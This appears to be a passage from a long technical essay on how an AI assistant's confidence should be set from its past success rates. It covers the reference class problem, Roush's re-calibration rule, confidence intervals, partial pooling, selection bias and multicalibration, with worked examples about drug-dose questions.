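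2. It flags 9 of the dangerous pairs and 99 of the 990 safe ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged pairs, about 8%, are dangerous.
3. Having flagged a pair, and knowing nothing else about it, the assistant should be about 8% confident that the pair is dangerous.
4. Calibrationism requires it to be 90% confident.

A calibrationist can reply that the fourth step uses the wrong class, and that it should use the reliability of the assistant's *flags*, which is 8%, rather than that of all its verdicts. This reply works for the example, but it makes the view depend on a choice of class that the original rule left unstated. Once we separate flags from other verdicts, we could also separate flags on common drugs from flags on rare ones. And if a flagged pair is obviously harmless on other grounds, the 8% rate for all flagged pairs is no longer the right guide either. The assistant would then be relying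 on first-order evidence where calibrationists had wanted it to rely on its record.

Defenders of calibrationism disagree about how much first-order evidence should count. Steel (2015) argues that confidence should depend only on the higher-order evidence. Ye (2023), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, grants that the traditional view faces serious difficulties and proposes Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism to avoid them. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguishes being *permitted* to use a base rate as one's probability from being *required* to, and allows for judgements that don't assign a single probability. Levi's distinction seems right for the drug checker, which may use 8% until it learns something that sets this pair apart.

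### Correcting confidence by the record

Sherrilyn Roush's rule begins with the confidence that the reasoner already has. In Roush's *Second Guessing*, a witness is 95% sure that John is the murderer, then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Roush's rule for revising the 95% is

P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = x and PR(q | P_old(q) = x) = y) = y.

If a reasoner's confidence in a claim is x, and the claim's objective probability given that confidence is y, the reasoner should change its confidence to y. For example, a reasoner that is 90% sure of an answer, and is right 70% of the time when it is 90% sure, should become 70% sure. If it were right 97% of the time, it should become 97% sure.

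The rule follows from the philosopher David Lewis's *Principal Principle*: if you think the objective probability of q is y, your confidence in q should be y. The reasoner knows that it is 90% confident in this answer, and that answers it holds with 90% confidence have a 70% probability of being right. It infers that this answer has a 70% probability of being right, so the principle requires it to be 70% confident.

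Unlike a flat rate of 50% for everything, the rule keeps some of the original reasoning, because the initial confidence determines which point on the reasoner's *calibration curve* to use. This curve gives the probability of being right at each level of confidence. The same reasoner might be right 60% of the time when it is 60% sure, in which case it would leave its confidence in those answers unchanged.

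*Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the rule to people who are unsure of their own calibration curve. The pilot is 99% sure that she has enough fuel, but thinks there is a 50% chance that hypoxia has made her confidence unreliable. If it has, she has no idea what the true probability is, so she averages over the possibilities and gets 50%. Her new confidence is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%. In Schoenfield's version, she dropped to 50% because half of all such calculations were wrong, while here 50% is the chance that she is impaired.

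Roush's rule, PR, settles how to use a success rate once someone has chosen a reference class, but it leaves that choice implicit. Roush defines the calibration curve for one person and one proposition, but concedes that nobody could collect enough evidence to be certain of such a curve. In practice the record covers similar matters, and the reasoner should use "the most specific reference class" that it has reason to think relevant and has data for. This is close to Reichenbach's rule and has the same problem when classes overlap, as "answers held at 90%" and "answers on arithmetic" do.

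The choice of questions can also make a record misleading. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asks when it is fair to infer that people are irrationally overconfident if, say, only 60% of the opinions they hold with 80% confidence are true. Even a sensible reasoner would do badly on questions picked for being tricky, and if it lowered its confidence on ordinary questions to match that record, it would become underconfident.

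Disagreement also narrows the reference class. In Roush's example, two friends who are equally reliable at arithmetic split a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45. If each is right 90% of the time, applying that rate here would give both answers a probability of 90%, which is impossible because they can't both be right. Roush concludes that the case has no answer without further information. It would help to know how often each friend has been right when they disagreed.

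Narrowing the reference class also stops the reasoner from doubting itself forever. After lowering its confidence from 90% to 70%, it could ask how reliable it is at 70%. But only cases in which it began at 90% and corrected itself to 70% are relevant, and these form a smaller class than the one it just used. Each further correction needs a narrower class still, so the data soon run out, and Roush thinks the reasoner should stop there.

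### The generality problem

In *A non-probabilist principle of higher-order reasoning*, Talbott (2016) also justifies changes in confidence by evidence of reliability, in this case the reliability of the cognitive processes that produced a belief. This raises the question of which process produced the belief, an old difficulty for *reliabilism*, the theory associated with Alvin Goldman that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

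Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out the difficulty, known as the *generality problem*, in 1998. Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes there is one nearby. Her belief comes from vision, from vision in good light, from recognising trees by their leaves, and from the exact pattern of light that reached her eyes. Each description names a type of process with its own success rate. If the relevant type is "vision", a belief based on a glimpse at dusk is as well justified as one based on a long look at noon. If the type is so narrow that only this belief falls under it, its reliability is either 0 or 1, and every true belief is justified. Conee and Feldman required a solution to choose the type on principle, give sensible verdicts and stay true to the spirit of reliabilism.

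The reliabilist's problem has the same structure as the reference class problem, though a reliabilist has some advantages over a forecaster. Only types of belief-forming process count, which rules out "beliefs formed on a Tuesday". Justification may also require only a high enough rate, in which case it doesn't matter whether the right figure is 93% or 97%. But a reliabilist needs there to be a fact about which type is the right one, even if nobody knows it, while a forecaster can settle for a useful class.

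William Alston proposed that psychology determines the relevant type of process, which is the function the mind actually carries out in going from input to belief. Critics reply that a mind carries out many functions at once, at different levels of detail. This reply is at least as strong for a language model, which runs the same network on every question, so at the broadest level all its answers come from one process.

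James Beebe added a statistical test in 2004. He chose the broadest class of cases that use the same mental procedure and that no relevant factor divides further, which is the same as Salmon's homogeneous class. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson then argued that the test either fails to pick out a class or picks out one whose success rate is 0 or 1.

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is "believing p on the basis of evidence e". This identifies the type by the person's actual reasons, which most theories of justification need anyway. His proposal works well for the maple but badly for mathematics, because believing a true theorem on the basis of even a hopeless argument leads to a true belief every time.

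Mark Heller left the choice to context, so whoever assesses the belief fixes the type. Olsson appealed to the categories people naturally use, which their descriptions tend to converge on. Both proposals explain how we manage to talk about reliability, but they help less in deciding how far to trust an unfamiliar kind of reasoner, because assessors may disagree and the familiar categories may not fit. Comesaña and others argue that rival theories face the problem too, much as Hájek does for probability.

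### A checked proof from a poor prover

Suppose a reasoner has written 100 proofs, and only 20 were valid. Its next proof passes a check. Under guess calibration with the class "its proofs", it should be 20% confident that this proof is valid. But the check is new information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* observes that a person's reliability varies with the method used. The natural class is now "its proofs that passed this check". Whether that class has a higher success rate depends on how many faulty proofs the check lets through.

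| Check | Valid proofs that pass (of 20) | Faulty proofs that pass (of 80) | Share of passing proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The reasoner rereads its proof | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| An outside referee reads it | 19 | 4 | 83% |
| A formal proof checker accepts it | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Rereading barely helps, because the weakness that led the reasoner to a faulty step is likely to keep it from noticing the fault. Relying on rereading is close to the cocky pilot's mistake of treating a suspect calculation as evidence of its own correctness. Independence allows the reasoner to rely on the referee and the proof checker, because they don't depend on its own judgement. The pilot could likewise check her blood oxygen with a finger oximeter. A normal reading would move her into the class of pilots who are thinking clearly, but it wouldn't test her calculation the way a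 proof checker tests a proof.

A reasoner's track record still matters when the check on its work is imperfect. Suppose the reasoner writes 1,000 proofs, of which two are valid, and sends them all to a referee who passes 95% of valid proofs and 5% of faulty ones. About two valid proofs and 50 faulty ones will pass, so a proof that passes has only about a 4% chance of being valid. The chance is this low, even with an accurate referee, because nearly all the proofs submitted are faulty.

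When a formal checker verifies every step of a proof, the number of failed attempts hardly matters, and a poor record on proofs is no reason to doubt that the formal statement is true. It may still be a reason to doubt that the statement expresses the question someone asked, since faulty wording accounted for two of the "solved" conjectures in the experiment by Khaitan and colleagues. The relevant record is then how often the reasoner's formal statements have matched the intended questions. If the reasoner only reports that a checker accepted the proof, the accuracy of its past reports of this kind matters too, unless the overseer reruns the checker.

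## How narrow the class of similar questions should be

Details such as a proof passing a check, or two friends disagreeing about a bill, narrow the class of relevant past cases and leave less evidence about its success rate. Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but it is hard to apply without knowing how many cases make statistics reliable. Statisticians approach this problem by comparing two kinds of error.

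*Bias* is the difference between a class's true success rate and the true rate for questions like the target question. It tends to be large when the class is too broad, and grading more answers doesn't reduce it. *Variance* measures how much the observed rate would change if other questions from the same class had come up. It is large when the class is small. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, apply the standard formula to a language model's accuracy on a topic:

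expected squared error = bias² + variance.

For n independent questions and a true rate p, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard deviation.

Suppose the assistant's true success rates are the ones in its log, 90% on all questions and 65% on drug doses. If the operator uses all 1,000 answers to predict success on a dose question, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point but a bias of 25 points. An estimate from only the 40 dose questions has a standard deviation of 7.5 points but no bias, so it is much more accurate.

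For a dose question in Portuguese, narrowing the class again would probably make the estimate worse. Suppose the true rate for such questions is 75%. An estimate from the two graded answers has a typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) of 31 points. An estimate from the 40 dose questions has a bias of 10 points and a standard deviation of 7.5, so its typical error is 12.5 points. The 40 questions give the smaller error if the true rate for Portuguese dose questions is between about 33% and 87%. Outside that range the two answers would give the smaller error, but the operator would need many more graded answers to know that the rate was outside it.

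### Intervals for the running example

A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved an observed rate. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* calculates this from exact binomial probabilities. The lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the same for a result this bad or worse. For two right answers out of two, the lower end solves p² = 0.025, so p = 0.158. The upper end is 100%, because an assistant that never fails would also get two out of two.

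| Past questions counted | Right | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Medical questions | 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Questions asking for a drug dose | 26 of 40 | 65% | 48% to 79% |
| Questions in Portuguese | 47 of 50 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| Drug-dose questions in Portuguese | 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |

The interval for dose questions lies entirely below the interval for all questions, so the lower rate on doses is probably not luck. The interval for Portuguese questions contains the interval for all questions, so the log is only weak evidence that the assistant does better in Portuguese. Under Kyburg's rule, of these two rates, only the dose rate would override the overall rate.

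Many published error margins use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation calculated from that rate. This works badly in small classes. For two right answers out of two, the calculated standard deviation is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For the Portuguese questions, it runs from 87% to just over 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

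The Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval, which is a closer approximation, or a Bayesian interval that treats all true rates as equally likely beforehand. For two correct answers out of two, the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100% and the Bayesian interval from 29% to 99%, which is still too wide to help a nurse decide about a dose. All of these intervals measure only variance. The interval for all questions is the narrowest in the table but the most misleading for a question about a dose.

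### Partial pooling

An operator can combine the 65% rate for dose questions with the 80% rate for medical questions by using *partial pooling*, which gives the data on dose questions more weight as it grows.

The calculation starts with a *prior*, which is a probability distribution for the small class's success rate before looking at its data. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). It acts like a record of a right answers and b wrong ones. If the class then has k right answers out of n, we multiply the prior by the probability of that result, which is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). The product is proportional to

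p^(a+k−1) × (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1),

which is another beta distribution, with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n). Let m = a + b be the number of questions the prior is worth, and let r = a/m be its success rate. The estimate is then

(k + mr)/(n + m) = [n/(n + m)] × (k/n) + [m/(n + m)] × r.

Suppose the AI got 26 of 40 dose questions right (65%), and its rate for medical questions is 80%. If the prior for dose questions counts as 20 questions at the medical rate, it adds 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. The estimate for dose questions is then (26 + 16)/(40 + 20) = 70%, with two thirds of the weight on the observed 65% and one third on the 80%.

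The operator can repeat the step for Portuguese dose questions. A prior worth 20 questions at the new rate of 70% contributes 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so the estimate is (2 + 14)/(2 + 20) = 73%. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from 53% to 89%, compared with 16% to 100% for the two Portuguese answers alone. Nearly all of this extra precision comes from assuming that dose questions in Portuguese resemble other dose questions.

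The calculation also counts the answers to the 40 dose questions twice, because the medical rate already includes them. The assistant got 90% of the other 60 medical questions right, and pooling towards that rate would give 73% for dose questions instead of 70%.

#### What pooling assumes

Pooling assumes there is no known reason for the small class to be much easier or harder than the rest of the larger one. If the assistant confused decimal commas with decimal points, Portuguese dose questions would be unusually hard, and pooling would hide the problem until the log contained enough failures.

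Pooling also assumes that the graded answers are a fair sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, used chatbot conversations in which users rated every response to test the effect of an unfair sample. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. The resulting bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

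#### Who chooses the weight

Choosing the weight m means assuming how much success rates vary within the larger class. With a beta prior, the variance of the true rates is r(1 − r)/(m + 1). If r is 80% and m is 20 questions, success rates on medical topics have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 20 points, m would be only 3 and the dose estimate would be 66%. If it were 3 points, m would be about 177 and the estimate would be 77%.

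An operator with many classes can estimate this variation from the log instead of guessing it, a method called *empirical Bayes*. Fogliato and colleagues tested it on four small language models by sampling questions from large benchmarks and comparing the estimates for each topic with the accuracy on the full dataset. They pooled the topics by moving each one's observed rate towards a prediction based on the others. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, this reduced the mean squared error by 30% on average compared with each topic's own rate. The estimates stayed close to the prediction for topics with 15 questions or fewer, and close to the observed rate for larger topics. On BIG-bench tasks where the models wrote their own answers, pooling was slightly worse than using the topic's own rate.

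With only a few classes, somebody has to choose the weight by judgement. Bowyer and colleagues warn that this choice can be arbitrary and introduce bias. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a set of priors and reports the range of results. If the operator considers any weight from 5 to 100 questions reasonable, the estimated success rate for dose questions would be between 67% and 76%. An overseer could then see whether the decision depends on the weight.

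The choice of larger class can matter more than the weight. With a prior worth 20 questions, pooling the two Portuguese dose answers towards the dose rate gives an estimate of 73%, while pooling them towards the Portuguese rate of 94% gives 95%. We therefore still face the reference class problem when we choose which rate to pool towards. In this case we have a reason to prefer the dose rate, because the log shows a clear difference between dose questions and the rest but no clear difference between Portuguese and other languages.

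An experiment by Kawano and colleagues also suggests that the value an estimate is pooled towards matters a great deal. They estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft model, on 34 types of task, using about 27 graded answers per type. The typical error was 8.2 points when they used only each type's own rate, and pooling all the types towards a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when they added data on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and pooled related types together.

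### Choosing a class after seeing the results

Searching a log by topic can turn up misleading classes by chance, just as searching a system's internal numbers can. Suppose an assistant has a true success rate of 90% on every topic, and its log contains ten questions on each of 20 topics. Each topic has a 35% chance of a perfect score, so at least one will almost certainly have one. The chance that at least one topic will score 70% or less is 77%. An operator might mistake these chance results for evidence that the assistant is flawless on one topic and weak on another.

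A confidence interval doesn't correct for this if the operator calculates it only for the topic that stood out. A 95% interval can miss the true rate one time in 20, and a topic that stands out is more likely than the others to be one of the misses.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of questions that people find easy, provides a real example. Four people answered each of 315 candidate questions, and 80% of their answers were right. The team then removed the questions that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly, along with others that had faults such as ambiguous wording. Of the same people's answers to the remaining 136 questions, 91% were right. Part of the rise is real, because the remaining questions were easier or clearer. But the 91% is based on the same answers that helped select the questions, so another four people would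 probably do a little worse.

The team also kept a question only if at least one AI model on a small panel had got it wrong in four tries. Kelly and colleagues say that the resulting questions are not a uniform sample of everyday questions. The later scores aren't a matter of luck, since 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the team had finished collecting questions. But an overseer who wants the error rate on ordinary easy questions would probably get too high a figure from this test.

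The simplest protection against selection bias is to fix the classes before grading. For example, the operator could commit to reporting separate rates for dose questions, other medical questions and everything else, whatever those rates turn out to be. If the log already exists, the operator can search one half of it for interesting classes and measure their rates only on the other half. This removes the selection bias but leaves half as many answers for the estimate.

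Another approach is to correct for the number of classes tried. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed 5% chance of error by that number. If dose questions stood out among 20 topics, their interval needs a 99.75% confidence level, which widens it from 48–79% to 40–85%. The interval still lies below the overall rate of 90%, so the assistant's weakness on doses is probably real even if the operator found it by searching. But the correction works only if the operator counts every class examined, including those dropped after a quick look. Software that searches thousands of classes would need a much larger correction.

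Pooling helps here too. If an AI has answered all ten questions on a topic correctly, pooling that record with a prior worth 20 questions at 90% lowers its estimated accuracy from 100% to 93%.

### How quickly success varies between similar tasks

An assistant would have little reason to separate questions about drug doses from other medical questions if it did about equally well on all of them. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance varies among tasks that use the same data. They took 31 datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and transport, in which each row describes a case, such as a patient or a flight. A model saw most of a row and estimated the probability of something left out, such as whether the patient had diabetes. They created 316 tasks by hiding different columns,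 and scored each by AUC, the same measure as AUROC, which here shows how well the model's estimates separated cases with the outcome from cases without it.

For GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 81% of the variance in these scores was among tasks on the same dataset, and only 19% was between datasets. Many datasets had some tasks on which the model scored above 0.9 and others on which it did worse than chance. The model's average score on a dataset's other columns also predicted its score on the main task poorly. So an overseer takes a considerable risk by approving a model for one medical task because it did well on another from the same records.

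Much of this variation reflects how predictable each column is, not how much the model knows about the subject. Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by the score of a conventional program trained on that task's own data, as a stand-in for the best achievable result. The share of variance between datasets then rose to 53%. So the model was stronger in some subjects than in others, but knowing the subject wasn't enough to predict its success on a particular task. Someone deciding whether to use the model's answers needs the absolute success rate, which was the measure that varied most within datasets.

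The spread of the model's own predictions on the new task was a better predictor of its performance. Models tended to do better on tasks where their predictions varied widely from case to case than on tasks where they gave nearly the same probability to everyone. For GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, this spread accounted for about 60% of the variance in AUC across the main tasks. Measuring it requires no graded answers, so an operator could use it to group even ungraded tasks. There were still clear exceptions, and Ren and colleagues recommend the measure for screening tasks, not as a replacement for graded tests.

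#### Learning which records to borrow

In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) trained a small language model to recognise the kind of questions it was given. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to create thousands of *slices*, which are mixes of questions such as 80% biology and 20% history. For each slice they calculated a *precision curve*, which gives the share of right answers among those above each confidence level. They then trained the small model to predict the curve from 20 of the slice's questions, without the correct answers. The training penalised overestimates of precision five times as heavily as underestimates.

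They tested the method on PaLM2-Large, a Google model from 2023. For each slice, they wanted to find a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the answers were right.

| Source of the precision curve | Slices where the threshold met the 90% target |
|---|---|
| All training questions together | 64% |
| Average of the curves for each subject | 78% |
| 20 graded answers from the slice itself | 47% |
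| Prediction from 20 ungraded questions | 85% |

The 20 graded answers from exactly the right class were too few to give a stable curve, and the stable curve for all the questions came from the wrong mixture of subjects. The trained program did better than either because it had learned from thousands of other slices which records were relevant to which questions, much as pooling does with hand-picked classes. But its thresholds were stricter, so its recall, the share of right answers kept, was 80%, compared with 88% for the curve from all the questions.

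The program also did reasonably well on new kinds of material. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the team left ten combinations of genre and language out of training. On mixtures of these, the predicted thresholds met the 90% target 74% of the time, compared with 63% for the general curve.

### Repeated tries and close variants

The narrowest class with more than one member is repeated tries at a single question, and the next narrowest adds close variants of that question. *Humanity's First Exam* measures both. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times.

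To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four tries, picked at random from the six, would all be right. If a model got five of the six right, 5 of the 15 ways to pick four tries avoid the error, so the chance is one third. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 tries are right.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged only 86% on the 16-try measure. For someone who asks one such question once, the chance of a right answer is still about 97%. The 86% matters to someone who needs the same task done correctly every time despite small changes in wording, such as a clinic that runs every prescription through the assistant.

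If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would be right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because the failures cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, got 97.8% of single tries right and had a 97.5% chance of getting four out of four. Its answers to a given question were almost always all right or all wrong, so rerunning a question would reveal little. Weaker models were less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 69% of single tries right and had a 53% chance of getting four out of four, so it would correct many of its errors on a second try.

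An operator who can run only two or three tries per question can use the beta calculation again to pull each question's rate towards the rate for other questions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses this kind of model for repeated tests of a single system. It also pools results across prompt templates to estimate how much performance depends on the wording.

Among the 12 best models, failing one question in a family of close variants only weakly predicted failing the others, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.20. Suppose a model gets 94% of questions consistently right and the correlation is 0.15. If it fails one variant, its chance of getting another right falls only to 0.94 × (1 − 0.15), or about 80%. If it gets one right, the chance rises only to about 95%. So a pharmacist who sees an assistant correctly answer a reworded dose question has learned only a little about whether it will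 get the original right.

Different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. Other models' results on the exact question can therefore reveal a difficulty that a system's own results on close variants would not show. This is consistent with the phi-4 experiment, where earlier models' results on the same questions greatly improved the estimates. But somebody must know the right answer to grade those results, so they can't provide a success rate for a new question that nobody has yet answered reliably.

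## Keeping confidence accurate in many overlapping classes

Calibration over a whole log can hide errors that cancel, as it did when the assistant stated 90% on every question. Another assistant might state 80% confidence on 500 questions about US state capitals and on 500 requests for citations to academic papers. If it gets 95% of the capitals and 65% of the citations right, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is underconfident by 15 points on capitals and overconfident by 15 points on citations. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) use these two topics in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* to argue that calibration is too weak a guarantee for systems with so many uses.

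Errors in confidence can also cancel within a single topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined answers about computer security from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, after correcting its confidence topic by topic. Among the 87 answers with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, confidence averaged 76% and accuracy was 75%. But the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning for 34 of the 87, and only half of these 34 were right, compared with 91% of the other 53.

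The classes that matter may be defined by features other than subject, such as how many correct answers a question has or what language it is in. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on 12,000 factual questions. Accuracy rose with the number of acceptable answers, but estimated confidence fell, because disagreement among equally correct answers lowered it. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covers eight model families and over 100 languages, reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages.

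### Calibration within every listed class

An assistant is calibrated within a class S if, for every confidence p that it states there,

P(right | stated confidence = p and the question is in S) = p.

*Multicalibration* requires confidence to be calibrated in every class in a chosen collection, and the classes may overlap. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. It covers only the classes in the collection, so an assistant can be calibrated on dose questions and on Portuguese questions but badly miscalibrated on dose questions in Portuguese, because other answers in each class can offset the errors in the overlap. An operator who cares about the overlap has to add it to the collection as a separate class.

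A weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, requires only that the mean confidence in each class match the class's success rate. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence on 20 dose questions and 40% on another 20. Its mean confidence is 65%, which matches its success rate if it gets 26 of the 40 right. But if it gets 13 of those 26 from each set, the 90% is 25 points too high and the 40% is 25 points too low. A matching average is enough for a clinic that wants to know how many wrong doses to expect in a month, but the 90% would mislead a nurse who sees it beside one answer. Multicalibration prevents this by treating "dose questions answered at 90%" as a class of its own.

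No finite log can establish perfect multicalibration, so the definition in use allows some error. Detommaso and colleagues average the squared gap between confidence and success rate across the confidence levels within a class, weighting each level by its number of answers. The result must be less than a tolerance α divided by the class's share of all questions. If α is 0.001, the typical gap (the square root of that average) can be up to 4.5 points in a class that makes up half of all questions, and up to 16 points in one that makes up 4%, as dose questions do in the running example. For dose questions in Portuguese, which make up 0.2%, the gap can be up to 71 points, so the definition guarantees very little.

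### The correction algorithm

The standard algorithm starts with whatever confidences the assistant states and adjusts them using graded answers:

1. For each listed class and each stated confidence, compare that confidence with the success rate.
2. Find the combination where the share of all answers multiplied by the squared gap is largest.
3. Change the confidence for those answers to their observed success rate.
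4. Repeat until every listed class is within the tolerance.

Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence for each of the 1,000 answers in its log, and the operator lists four classes: all questions, medical questions, dose questions and Portuguese questions.

| Round | Answers considered | Number | Stated confidence | Success rate | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dose questions | 40 | 90% | 65% | 0.0025 |
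| 1 | Medical questions | 100 | 90% | 80% | 0.0010 |
| 1 | Portuguese questions | 50 | 90% | 94% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Portuguese questions | 2 | 65% | 100% | 0.0002 |
| 2 | All questions | 960 | 90% | 91% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Portuguese questions | 48 | 90% | 94% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Medical questions | 60 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

In round 1 the algorithm lowers the confidence on dose questions to 65%. This also corrects the medical class, because dose questions caused its whole shortfall. But correcting one class also changes the confidence on answers it shares with other classes, which may make a previously accurate class inaccurate, so the algorithm has to keep checking.

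Each correction lowers the Brier score on the log. If a set of answers has stated confidence v and success rate u, its mean squared error is

u(1 − u) + (v − u)².

Changing v to u removes the second term, so the score for the whole log falls by the share of answers corrected times the squared gap, shown in the table's last column. Round 1 lowers it from 0.09 to 0.0875. If the operator corrects only gaps of at least 5 points that affect at least 4% of answers, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.0001. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process must stop after at most 900 corrections. Halving the minimum share would double that limit.

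The algorithm's main weakness appears in round 2, where the largest remaining entry comes from the two dose questions in Portuguese, both of which the assistant got right. With a strict enough tolerance, the algorithm would raise the confidence for such questions to 100% based on those two answers.

### How much data the guarantee needs

It takes about 350 graded answers to measure a success rate near 65% to within 5 points at 95% confidence. An operator who picks answers at random would have to grade about 8,750 to include 350 dose questions, and about 175,000 to include 350 dose questions in Portuguese. The total is inversely proportional to the class's share of all answers, unless the operator deliberately grades more answers from the rare class.

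Adding classes increases the number of answers needed much less than adding rare classes does. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 classes, the operator needs about 830 answers in each class instead of 350. For 1,000 classes, the operator needs about 1,500. The number needed per class grows with the logarithm of the number of classes.

Greater precision requires much more data, especially for multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the data needed to reach an expected calibration error of ε grow as 1/ε³ for multicalibration and as 1/ε² for plain calibration. Reducing the error from 5 points to 1 therefore takes 125 times as much data for multicalibration and 25 times as much for plain calibration. The best guarantee for the original 2018 algorithm grew as 1/ε⁷, which gives a factor of about 78,000 for the same reduction.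 Plain calibration needs less data because an assistant can achieve it by estimating its base rate and stating that figure every time. The 1/ε³ rate for multicalibration applies when the list of classes grows as the target error shrinks. For a short, fixed list, the data grow as 1/ε², although the bound doubles with each class added.

### Tests on language models

Databases about people come with ready-made classes such as age and sex, but questions to a chatbot don't. Detommaso and colleagues created classes by clustering questions with similar meanings and by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it required high-school knowledge. They then corrected the P(True) confidences of four models, all small by today's standards, on six sets of questions.

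The original algorithm overfitted badly, and its Brier score was worse than plain calibration's on all six sets. Detommaso and colleagues changed it to estimate corrections from larger groups of answers, skip very small groups, and stop once the score on separate data no longer improved. The revised version slightly beat plain calibration on five of the six sets. On MMLU, for example, it scored 0.225, compared with 0.230 for plain calibration.

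The benefit was much clearer within subjects. With classes built from the yes-or-no answers, the typical gap between confidence and success was 8 points in medicine, compared with 23 under plain calibration, and 9 points in law, compared with 22. The revised algorithm did better in 12 of MMLU's 16 broad subjects, but in religion the gap was 25 points instead of 18. An overseer interested in one subject therefore has to check the result for that subject, even if the correction helps on average.

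Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested longer texts. They had two small models write biographies of 8,541 people, split the text into separate claims and used a language model to check the claims. They formed 77 overlapping classes from facts such as each person's sex. In one test, plain calibration left an average squared error 263 times as large in the worst class as in the whole dataset. The ratio is this large partly because it compares squared errors and the overall error was tiny. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst class, which is still a large error.

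Adding the classes to the correction reduced the worst gap to 8 points and slightly improved the overall figure. This correction used logistic regression, with the original confidence and the class memberships as inputs. In theory, the method guarantees only that average confidence matches the success rate in each class. Yet its worst-class error was lower than the round-by-round algorithm's for both models and all three kinds of confidence that Liu and Wu tried. This is probably because it estimates one adjustment per class from all the class's answers, while the algorithm makes separate estimates at each confidence level from far fewer answers.

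Fedorova and colleagues added classes based on how the model reasoned. They had another language model read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and record features such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step independently. They then compared Brier scores on new questions from four tests. The added tests were MMLU-Pro, which is a harder version of MMLU, and two that ask for short factual answers.

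| Classes used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain calibration) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of class lowered the score by 4.5% to 15% compared with topics alone. On three of the four tests, features of the reasoning helped more than topics did, and they also made confidence more accurate within topics that the correction had never used. This suggests that doubt expressed in a model's reasoning is a similar warning sign in many subjects. The method only requires features of the written reasoning to be associated with errors, even if the reasoning isn't a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

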